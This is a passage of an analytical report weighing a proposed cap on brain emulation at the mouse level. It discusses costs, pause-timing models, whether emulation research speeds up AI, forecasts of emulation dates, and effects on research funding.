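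However, the comparison with wages leaves out a benefit of copying, since an employer cannot hire the same person twice at any salary. If only a few people in the world had the judgment to oversee a dangerous AI project, a second copy of one of them might be worth 200 times her salary. A reply consistent with the memo is that AI will do nearly any mental task better and more cheaply by then. This limits the case for copying to jobs where trustworthy workers are harder to find than capable ones.

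If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation would cost no more than a person after 11 to 15 years, but competing AI models would get cheaper too. At the 2019 workshop, Tallinn compared trying to keep people competitive with AI to helping horses keep up with cars.

Distillation, which means training a small neural network to imitate the emulation, would save even more. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that matching the brain's mental work might take only 10¹⁵ operations a second. About 15 H100s could do that much arithmetic for about $30 an hour. But nobody knows whether a distilled copy would keep the person's values and memories over months, and training it might require running the full emulation through years of experience. A mouse cap would allow people to run the distilled copy, which counts as a simulation, but would ban making the human emulation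 needed to train it.

### Whether a copy would still be the person

An emulated human with slightly wrong rules for learning might seem normal at first and then change like someone on a powerful drug. The memo warns that it might be "effectively drunk or insane". The memo distinguishes between how neurons respond from moment to moment and how they change over hours and days. The moment-to-moment behavior seems fairly robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Learning appears much more sensitive. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a night without sleep makes it harder to retain what happened the day before.

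To test whether an emulation stays sane for a year of its own life, a laboratory would have to run it for that year, which would take 73 days at five times human speed. At $40,000 an hour, one test of one person would cost about $70 million.

Salamon's saved copies would partly solve the problem. If a laboratory restored the emulation to the same state every morning, the emulation would have to remain itself for only a day. It could leave notes for the next morning's copy, which wouldn't remember the previous day. That might be good enough for reviewing code or judging whether an AI's answer was honest. It would work poorly for research that requires months of growing familiarity with a problem, and each reset would erase a day of someone's life.

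The memo also questions whether a perfect copy would be more trustworthy than an AI, since researchers can look inside language models and, by the time they can emulate a person, will have put far more effort into designing and testing AI than into testing people. This part is less convincing. Every neuron of an emulation would be visible too, and the original person would have a record of decades of decisions and relationships with friends and colleagues, which a language model lacks. But that record would come from a life among equals, in which lying had consequences, and might be a poor guide to how someone behaves as one of 50 copies with control over the most powerful technology in the world.

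Living people can also supervise AI. They have the same human values as an emulated person, can use AI tools to help them, and don't have to be killed for a brain scan first. An emulated supervisor is better only if the work needs multiple copies of a particular person or more speed than living people can provide.

### Why the plans depend on a pause

The three plans also have a timing problem, because the memo forecasts advanced AI well before human emulation. Even with that AI's help, people would have to learn how neurons change (3 to 12 months), check the results on an emulated mouse (2 to 4 months) and scan a human brain (2 to 4 months). They would have to do most of this in order, since scanning a person is pointless until the method works on a mouse. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than 12 months as a realistic one.

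During that year, AI would keep improving, leaving little for slower and more expensive human copies to do when they arrived. According to the memo, emulation is therefore valuable mainly if a global pause stops AI from advancing while someone builds the emulations. Salamon considered a similar sequence, in which a partly controlled AI creates emulations, which then design a better AI. That works only if everyone is willing to wait for the emulations.

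A pause would also weaken the memo's argument about cost. The memo forecasts that the world will have computing power equal to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of that could run 20 emulations, which at five times human speed would do the work of 100 people. If a pause left most of the chips idle, the limit would be closer to 2,000 emulations doing the work of 10,000 people, and the chips would have few better uses.

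Whether the emulations arrive before the pause ends depends on how long they take to build, *T*, and how long the pause lasts on average, *L*. The memo assumes that the pause is equally likely to collapse in any month. The chance that it lasts long enough is then:

chance of arriving in time = e^(−T/L)

Here e is about 2.718. If work done beforehand brings the emulations *D* months sooner, so that they take *T* months instead of *T* + *D*, the chance improves by:

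gain = e^(−T/L) − e^(−(T + D)/L), which is never more than D/(eT)

Having the emulations *D* months earlier makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those *D* months. A small speedup therefore helps little when the pause is very stable, because the emulations would arrive in time anyway, or when it is very fragile, because they would still arrive too late. The gain from a small speedup is greatest when the average length of the pause equals the time it takes to build the emulations.

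The memo uses this to judge whether a donor should spend $100 million on emulation before advanced AI exists. It estimates that the money would save 0.3 months. With a build time of 12 months, the gain is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percent, and the author settles on 0.3 percent because the pause probably won't have the ideal length. The memo then gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful and, if so, a 10 percent chance that politics would permit a pause, or 1 percent for both. If both hold, the author guesses that getting emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these estimates gives a risk reduction of 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million.

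### What a cap would cost during a pause

The memo applies its formula to spending, and this report extends it to a mouse cap. Suppose that emulations take 12 months to build and that the pause lasts 12 months on average, which means it has about an 8 percent chance of collapsing each month. Without a cap, emulations have a 37 percent chance of being ready before the pause collapses. Now suppose that a cap adds 24 months, an invented figure, because governments have to repeal it and researchers have to do the work it prevented. The pause would then have to last 36 months, and the chance would fall to 5 percent.

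The cap would therefore reduce the chance of success by 32 percentage points. The shortcut D/(eT) doesn't work for such a long delay, because it gives a reduction of 74 percentage points, twice the chance of success before the cap. Multiplying the 32 points by the memo's 1 percent chance of such a world and its 10-point stake gives an increase in existential risk of 0.032 percentage points, or about three chances in 10,000.

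The table changes one guess at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | In time without a cap | In time with a cap | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 37% | 5% | 0.032 |
| Pause lasts 3 months on average | 2% | almost 0% | 0.002 |
| Pause lasts 5 years on average | 82% | 55% | 0.027 |
| Pause lasts 20 years on average | 95% | 86% | 0.009 |
| Emulations take 3 years to build | 5% | 1% | 0.004 |
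| Cap adds 6 months | 37% | 22% | 0.014 |
| Nobody ever repeals the cap | 37% | 0% | 0.037 |
| 10% chance of such a world | 37% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Stake of 1 point | 37% | 5% | 0.003 |
| 10% chance of such a world and a stake of 30 points | 37% | 5% | 0.95 |

Extending the pause from one year to five hardly changes the estimate of added risk, although length does matter if the pause is very short. The estimate depends much more on how likely such a world is and how much emulations would help in it, because it is proportional to both. There is almost no evidence for either number. Someone who thinks a global pause is fairly likely, and that trusted copies could make a large difference during it, could reasonably put the added risk near one percentage point. A reader who accepts the memo's doubts about trust and cost could put it a thousand times lower.

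Even the starting result, 0.032 percentage points, would amount to about 2.6 million deaths on average if the catastrophe killed everyone alive. But the calculation includes only the ways emulations could help. At the 2019 workshop, Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, warned that a single malicious person who was uploaded might gain control over everyone else. If human emulations were as likely to increase the risk by 10 points as to reduce it by 10, the expected loss from a cap would be zero.

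How long the delay lasted would depend partly on how governments wrote the cap. Under the basic cap, laboratories could do all the preparation beforehand, so after a repeal they would need only to run and correct the human emulation. They would not have emulated a monkey first, a precaution that the memo's author thinks a careful project might want. A cap that also banned human scans would add the months needed to scan a human brain. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance to reconsider the cap as soon as a global pause on AI began. They would already be meeting about AI, and to enforce the pause they would need to know where most of the world's large computers were.

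## Whether stopping partway would help AI capabilities more than safety

Some people who work on AI risk think emulation research will mostly help companies build more powerful AI, and will make people safer only if someone goes on to emulate a human. If they're right, stopping at the mouse could be worse than never starting. Safety plans that need an emulated human are based on a different assumption, that progress towards one is good or at least harmless.

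### Why half an emulation could be dangerous

These critics object to what would happen before a human emulation is finished. They think the finished emulation would be very valuable, because an emulated person could make themselves smarter and find a way to stop other AI from killing everyone.

Some of the brain's workings are much harder to learn than others, so researchers will almost certainly be able to copy part of what makes brains intelligent long before they can copy a person. The critics count even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron as a partial emulation.

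An AI company could take the parts that work and train a network to make up for the missing ones. Training is much better at making a system more capable than at making it more human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then drift as learning rules not taken from any brain began to change it. The company would have a stronger AI without the human values that were the reason for copying a person. The critics therefore expect emulation research to do harm when it has solved between 5 and 95 percent of the problems, and to help only after that.

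They don't think a project could avoid this by working in secret, since it would have to prevent leaks for many years. Leaving out the learning rules would reveal less but wouldn't help much either, because an emulated person who can't form new ideas or memories is probably no more useful than a language model.

The craze for virtual flies looks a bit like what the critics predict. According to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), developers were using the male connectome to play the video game Doom within days of its release. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a virtual fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. So people do pick up published brain data quickly and use training to cover the gaps, but nobody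 got a better AI out of it.

The critics accept that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far. They think this is because neuroscientists haven't yet learned enough that is worth copying. That could be true, but it leaves the critics without a clear example of the harm they expect.

### Stopping at the mouse

The critics don't discuss a rule that halts emulation at a particular species, so applying their argument to the mouse cap takes some guesswork. A permanent cap would rule out the safety benefits of emulating humans, but a mouse emulation good enough to form a fear memory would already contain a mammal's learning rules. One critic worries that someone could take an emulated mouse's cortex, enlarge it greatly and train it. The mouse cortex would need nearly 2,000 times as many neurons to match the human cortex, which has about 16 billion.

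Whether that would produce anything clever depends on how much of intelligence all mammals share. The cortex may learn in much the same way in every mammal, and people may be smarter mainly because they have more of it. Chen and Macosko's cell counts suggest this, since the regions that learn seem to grow by adding more of the same tissue. If so, a mouse emulation would reveal nearly everything an AI company could want from a brain, which would make the mouse about the worst place to stop.

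If human intelligence depends on things that mice lack, such as the granular prefrontal cortex or the network of interneurons that inhibit one another, an enlarged mouse cortex would be good only at what mice are good at. Stopping at the mouse would then keep the most dangerous mechanisms out of reach. Nobody knows how much human intelligence depends on such things. Mice and humans probably share the basic ways synapses change, but these may not be enough for planning or language.

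The basic cap wouldn't offer much protection even if the human mechanisms were the dangerous ones, because a company could still legally emulate a piece of human cortex to find out how the interneuron network works. Only a cap that also forbade partial emulations of primates would prevent that.

Planning to stop at the mouse also differs from stopping once you've got there, because by then the mouse research has already done its harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going on to a human would do 2 more units of harm and that a finished human emulation would do 10 units of good. Carrying on would be worthwhile only if the chance of finishing were above 20 percent. The critics expect most projects to stall, so they should prefer stopping at the mouse to carrying on, though they would rather have stopped much earlier.

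### Which part of the brain to decode first

Steven Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a whole person would probably do more harm than good. But he is enthusiastic about wiring maps, because he expects them to reveal more about drives than about learning.

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to decode the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the learning algorithms second, ideally with a long gap between them. If the learning algorithms came first, engineers would know how to build a brain-like AI before anyone knew how to make it care about people. He thinks neuroscience is currently going in that order, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

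A connectome of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, much as the weights of a trained network do, and shows only indirectly how the animal learned it. Neuroscientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so Byrnes expects a complete map to add little that would help build AI.

Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own peculiar job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Laboratories carefully characterize about ten groups a year. At that rate, characterizing them all would take several hundred years. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study first.

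Byrnes also argues that developers can build a powerful AI without understanding human drives, so they are unlikely to discover how the drives work along the way, and someone has to study them deliberately. However, anyone building a brain-like AI needs the learning algorithm.

He isn't very worried about the enlarged mouse cortex either, because he doubts that anyone could usefully run a copied brain without understanding it. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run Pong, a game from 1972, in real time if it simulates the chip one transistor at a time. This is a good reason to expect companies to look for the brain's algorithm instead of copying the tissue. It doesn't completely answer the critics, though, because a working mouse emulation would make that algorithm much easier to look for.

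The critics also reply that publishing a connectome makes partial emulations easier to build, and that AI safety researchers have a bad record when they try to trade a little acceleration for a lot of safety. They doubt that studying drives while avoiding the core of intelligence would explain how the values of a much smarter mind would change.

Some of the disagreement is about how soon advanced AI will arrive. One critic thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and assumes that nobody else agrees. With that much time, protecting a long delay could matter more than a small gain in understanding. Byrnes expects less time and thinks we need to work on alignment anyway. Given how fast AI has improved, he has the stronger case on timing, although his own plan is also slow, with a basic human connectome in 2040 or later.

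If Byrnes is right, a limit based on species is a poor way to address worries about AI capabilities. A cap that banned human scans would allow a mouse emulation that learns but forbid a map of a human hypothalamus, which would be safer. A rule based on his priorities would permit maps of drive circuits in any species and restrict work on how the cortex learns, even in mice. That rule would also prevent many of the memory experiments that neuroscientists want a mouse emulation for.

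### How much sooner AI would arrive

The memo that costed human emulations also estimates how much emulation research would speed up AI. Its answer is that spending $100 million before advanced AI exists would bring it forward by about a day:

time saved = neuroscience's share of AI progress × (spending ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience) × one year

The formula gives the same result whether advanced AI is 5 or 20 years away. A longer wait leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but it also makes the $100 million a smaller part of all the neuroscience done in that time, and these two effects cancel out.

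| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time saved | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

To estimate neuroscience's share of AI progress, the memo lists 20 major advances in deep learning between 1958 and 2022. Only two owed a lot to neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network, and the convolutional network, which processes images. Another five had a weak connection, and the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, had none worth mentioning. Neuroscience's contribution has also shrunk over time. The author thinks its share of current progress is most likely zero, and the 3 percent is an average that allows for the chance that this is wrong.

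This method works well if neuroscience helps AI in small, steady steps, but the critics are more afraid of a single discovery. The memo also covers that case, assuming a 20 percent chance per decade of a breakthrough that speeds up AI by five years. That averages one year per decade, which is the 10 percent in the table's last column. Combined with the central figure for spending, it gives 2.6 days. Because this is an average, the actual effect would be more like a 1 in 700 chance of getting advanced AI five years early.

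The spending share is the weaker part of the estimate because it assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. The critics would say that emulation money speeds up AI more than average, because its purpose is to get the workings of a brain into a computer. A mouse emulation might also cost far more than $100 million. If the effect grows in proportion to spending, the central figures imply that a billion dollars would bring AI forward by about eight days.

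The memo calls the acceleration negligible, but it also estimates that the same $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.0003 percentage points. Suppose an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days of preparation would then add about 0.0022 points, seven times the benefit. The harm outweighs the benefit if an extra year would reduce the risk by more than about 0.14 points, and most people who worry about AI probably think it would.

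The memo's own numbers therefore support the critics, even though it treats the acceleration as a small danger. Stopping permanently at the mouse makes the comparison worse, because the benefit came entirely from having human emulations during a pause. Work on the mouse would have to be justified by its value to medicine and basic science, and by what it taught us about drives. These benefits could easily be worth a day or a week, but the memo doesn't count them.

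### What AI could still take from a brain

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are not copies of brains. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo describes how far neuroscience and AI have grown apart. Anyone who thinks a mouse emulation would greatly help AI companies has to explain what it contains that those companies still need.

McCaleb (2026), one of the funders of brain-inspired AI research, grants in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that scaling up transformers has produced remarkable results. But he says that current systems can't plan far ahead or learn continuously, need far more examples than people do, and cope badly with unfamiliar situations. The criticism about planning is already dated, since language models now carry out long tasks by themselves. Learning continuously and learning from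 few examples are better candidates for what AI could gain from a mouse emulation, and both would depend on the learning rules that the emulation has to get right.

Brain research could also speed up AI by cutting its energy costs, even if it never gave AI a new ability. Flourish, a startup that studies cortical columns (small repeating structures in the cortex), says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the company hopes to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten and expects a breakthrough within five years.

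Stopping at the mouse would barely affect these projects. McCaleb's institute, Astera, has committed over $1 billion to brain-inspired AI, and Astera (2025) promised at least another $600 million for neuroscience. Coinlive reports that Astera is recording from living mice and plans to move on to monkeys and people. None of this work requires brain emulation. Astera also intends to share its results, so if it finds the brain's learning algorithm, other companies could use it whether or not anyone had emulated a mouse. The critics concede that emulation research would add much less danger in that case.

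The danger and the usefulness of human emulations are also linked. Using an emulated person to outsmart dangerous AI would work only if human brains can still do something important that AI can't. If they can, copying that ability into a computer is risky, because an AI company could take it. If AI has already overtaken the brain, there is little left to take, but the emulated person can't outsmart the AI either. Research on human drives would lose less of its value in that case, because an AI could be better than people at every task and still not care what happens to them.

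## When a cap would take effect, and whether it would drain support for earlier work

A ban on primate emulation would cause no direct loss until someone can emulate a primate. Forecasts for the first human emulation range from the 2040s to well into the next century, so that loss could be many decades away. But a ban could reduce support for work on flies and mice much sooner, because some people fund that work as a step towards emulating humans.

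### Four forecasts

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024. Thirty-three came from a list of experts on how the brain stores memories, and the other 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Each gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. To count, an emulation had to copy the brain's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its responses from the original's. The median years for 50 percent confidence were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for the human.

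Only 12 percent of the memory experts and 7 percent of the others replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract emulation enthusiasts in particular. The estimated date for humans is very rough, since respondents had to pick from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that anyone could, even in theory, build an emulation with the original's long-term memories from a preserved brain plus recordings from other members of the species. The figure rose to 62 percent if researchers had first recorded the individual's own brain cells, but nobody expects to do that across a whole human brain. Yet the group gave even odds that the first method, the only realistic one, will have worked by 2125.

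Schons based his forecast on trends in technology and conversations with more than 50 researchers. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Both dates depend on someone first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish. He calls the dates optimistic and says that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, and the costs could easily be ten times higher.

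The third forecast comes from a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about 70 researchers and program managers. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, consider a "coarse-grained" twin of the mouse brain feasible within five years. They put a primate twin at ten years and a human one at twenty. These twins would use a connectome and have a virtual body, unlike the digital twins of visual cortex. They warn that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be too optimistic and that ten- and twenty-year ones tend to be too cautious.

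The earliest date for a mouse emulation comes from Eon, which plans to produce one within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would mean 2028. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* casts doubt on that date because mapping part of the mouse's visual system took nine years. Eon also reports scanning one cubic millimeter of brain a month. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about 42 years. The company says it is speeding up, but to scan a mouse brain in two years it would have to average 21 times that rate, and that would leave no time to trace the neurons or build the model. It also advertises human uploads that take four months each, which would require scanning about 350,000 cubic millimeters a month.

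| Forecast | What would exist | Mouse | Monkey | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (medians, with 10% and 90% dates) | a copy whose responses nobody could tell from the original's | 2065 (2045–2095) | not asked | 2125 (2075–2200) |
| Schons | a convincing emulation of no particular individual | 2030s | no date | late 2040s |
| Zador and colleagues | a connectome-based twin, coarse in the mouse | about 2031 | about 2036 | about 2046 |
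| Eon | a mouse emulation | 2028 | no date | long-term goal |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they wouldn't have any one animal's memories or personality. The neuroscientists in the survey were estimating when something much harder would be achieved. A coarse twin could arrive decades before either, but might not qualify as an emulation. Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain mapping at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists don't agree on what "good enough" means.

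The forecasts also make different assumptions about funding. Zador and colleagues describe what a coordinated research program could do, and Schons assumes that somebody will pay for the work. The survey respondents had to say when an emulation would exist, so a careful respondent would have allowed for the chance that nobody funds one or that governments forbid it.

The neuroscientists answered the survey in 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. Schons wrote more recently but still doubts that AI will shorten the whole process very much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be prepared and imaged, and dozens of steps have to succeed one after another. According to the LessWrong memo, a human emulation should take only a year or so once very advanced AI exists. Schons's argument is a good reason to doubt that it would take only a few months, but a weaker reason to expect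 decades, since a capable AI could also design faster microscopes and run many laboratories at once. The survey's date for a human emulation now looks too late, at least for one that isn't of a specific person.

The cap would take effect when emulating a monkey became possible, which could be well before emulating a human did. Zador and colleagues don't say which primate they have in mind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a marmoset's brain detailed enough to trace its wiring would fill 11.6 exabytes, compared with about 1 for a mouse and 208 for a macaque. A laboratory that had succeeded with a mouse could therefore attempt a marmoset with about 12 times the data. If Schons is roughly right about the mouse, a cap could cause its first direct loss around 2040.

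### What the maps cost

The price of wiring maps is easier to track than that of other parts of the work, and it has fallen very fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, estimated what a complete mouse connectome would require. Schons reports that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Paying people to correct the software's mistakes would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

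Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions. Most of the saving comes from correcting fewer mistakes by hand. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts that work by a factor of about 80, which would lower Wellcome's figure from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million. E11 Bio is trying to prevent the mistakes by giving each neuron its own combination of colored proteins, so software can tell neighboring cells apart.

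Mapping a human brain is still far too expensive. Schons multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after it. That is more than he expects the entire first human emulation to cost, so his forecast for the late 2040s holds only if mapping gets several times cheaper by then. Correcting a single rodent neuron by hand now costs about $1,000. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron.

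Running the finished emulation would be a separate and much smaller expense for a mouse, though not for a person.

### Who would still pay for the mouse

Several of the largest funders have never asked for a running primate brain. Wellcome's estimate was for a map of the mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million program with 11 projects. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the program is meant to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a lower-resolution one of the human brain. The basic cap would allow both. Other mapping money has even less to do with emulation. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, wants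 to use the same technology across biology.

The cap wouldn't affect some projects on the human brain, because they build simulations without copying anyone's wiring. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), for example, describes a plan to scan volunteers from outside the head while they watch, listen, remember and describe things, then build a predictive model to guide treatment. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that collecting the data will take five years and that questions remain about whether the model will be useful or even feasible.

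Eon Systems is the clearest example of a group that treats the mouse as only a step. It describes its mission as "emulating human-scale intelligence", and its price list covers only people. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, cites both the financial opportunity and humanity's most pressing challenges as reasons to back it. Carboncopies, a nonprofit, maintains a roadmap to whole brain emulation and is writing an ethics framework that covers patients' consent and fair access. Most of that framework would be of little use if nobody could ever emulate a patient.

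Many researchers value work on the mouse brain as well as the goal of emulating a human one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls the human brain the ultimate goal, but the institute has spent years studying mouse cortex for its own sake. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer. He is now less sure that it would, and mainly values it as a tool for discovering how brains solve problems. A mouse emulation would serve much of that purpose.

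Enthusiasm for whole brain emulation also varies by place. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, said in a TEDxMIT talk quoted by the McGovern Institute that people in Silicon Valley "lean forward" when he mentions it, while people in Boston tend to give him suspicious looks. A cap would probably disappoint technology investors more than the public agencies that fund most academic neuroscience.

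Maps of the mouse brain would probably keep their support under a cap, because funders want them for ordinary neuroscience. Support for a running mouse emulation seems less secure. Among these groups, only Eon has set a date for one, and Eon wants to go on to humans. A permanent cap could therefore discourage mouse emulation, even though it was meant to allow it.

### What happens when the prize disappears

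Zanichelli and colleagues list among the advantages of emulating a mouse that success would probably "trigger massive investments in human-scale emulation". They give no evidence, and one of them works for Eon, but the claim is plausible. A working mouse emulation would ease the biggest scientific doubt about human emulation, the structure-to-function problem, and replace guesses about the cost with actual figures.

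If investors expect that rush, some will pay for the mouse emulation to be first in line for the human one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, puts the cost of the first mouse connectome at over $100 million, a mouse emulation at over $1 billion and a human emulation at over $10 billion. The mouse emulation is the most awkward of the three to fund, because it costs about ten times as much as the connectome but lacks the excitement of a human emulation.

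The table shows how a cap might affect three invented funders, each considering a mouse emulation that costs $1 billion. The second column is what the emulation is worth to them in itself, and the third is what they would add because it brings a human emulation closer.

| Funder's main interest | Worth of the mouse itself | Added worth as a step to humans | Pays under a permanent cap? | Chance of repeal needed |
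|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion | yes | none |
| Both | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion | no | 60% |
| Human uploading | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | no | 18% |

Under a permanent cap, two of the three funders would stop paying: the one who wants uploading and the one with mixed motives. If governments might lift the cap, the first would be easier to persuade, because even a small chance of a huge benefit is worth a lot. The funder with mixed motives would need much better odds. Delay would make both less willing to pay, since a benefit that might become legal in 20 years is worth less than one available now.

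In such a small field, losing researchers could matter as much as losing money. If a third of them joined because they hope to see a human emulation, a permanent cap could set back work on the fly and the fish as well. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the larval zebrafish has minimal medical or industrial use, so the main reason to emulate one is to prepare for something bigger. Emulating a mouse would remain a goal, but it draws fewer people into the field than the prospect of emulating a human.

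Under the basic cap, funders interested mainly in the human brain could still pay for partial human connectomes, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025* also estimates would cost over $1 billion, or for emulations of pieces of human cortex. That would keep some of them in the field, but it might also draw money away from work on the mouse. If the cap also banned human scans and partial emulations, these funders would have much less reason to stay.

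People who worry that emulation research will speed up AI, or that the mouse emulations might suffer, would be glad if the earlier work lost support. But losing the mouse emulations would defeat the purpose for anyone who supports the cap as a compromise that keeps the science.

### Reviewing the cap once a mouse works

Governments could promise to reconsider the cap when somebody has emulated a mouse. By then they would know whether the rules for inferring function from structure had worked in a mammal, what the project had cost, and how well the emulation predicted the results of live-mouse experiments its makers hadn't seen. They could check whether drug companies were using the emulation and whether AI companies had copied its learning rules. They might also know how much AI had done for psychiatry without emulation.

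The mouse project's records would also show how the laboratory had dealt with possible suffering, including how many broken versions it had run before one worked and whether anyone had noticed signs of distress and stopped the runs. If a laboratory had left thousands of malfunctioning mouse emulations running overnight, nobody should trust it to emulate a person.

A mouse emulation couldn't show whether the same rules hold in primates. Since the basic cap allows partial emulations, researchers could test that before the review by emulating a piece of macaque cortex. A government that wanted a useful review would fund those tests early. The review still couldn't establish whether a human emulation would be conscious.

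Promising a review would give a company that wants the cap lifted a reason to claim success too early, as Eon did with its fly, and to keep quiet about signs of distress. Governments would need to choose the tests before anyone claimed to have passed, and have outsiders run them. The best argument for a permanent cap is that the review would come at the worst moment politically. If Zanichelli and colleagues are right about the rush of investment, companies would lobby hardest just after a mouse emulation succeeded.

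A legislature can repeal a "permanent" law whenever it likes, and a rich industry that had emulated a mouse would ask it to. A planned review at least means that someone has gathered the evidence. What happens if the reviewers can't agree matters more. A cap that stays until governments vote to lift it protects possible victims better than one that lapses unless renewed, because its opponents have to make their case instead of just causing delay. It still gives funders some hope that the cap will be lifted.

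The time available for review depends on which forecast is right. The survey's dates leave 60 years between the first mouse emulation and the first human emulation, while Schons's leave perhaps 10 or 15, and less before the first monkey emulation. If advanced AI shortens the gap to months, a review that starts only when the mouse emulation works would become the main delay, so the reviewers should start while the mouse emulation is still being built.
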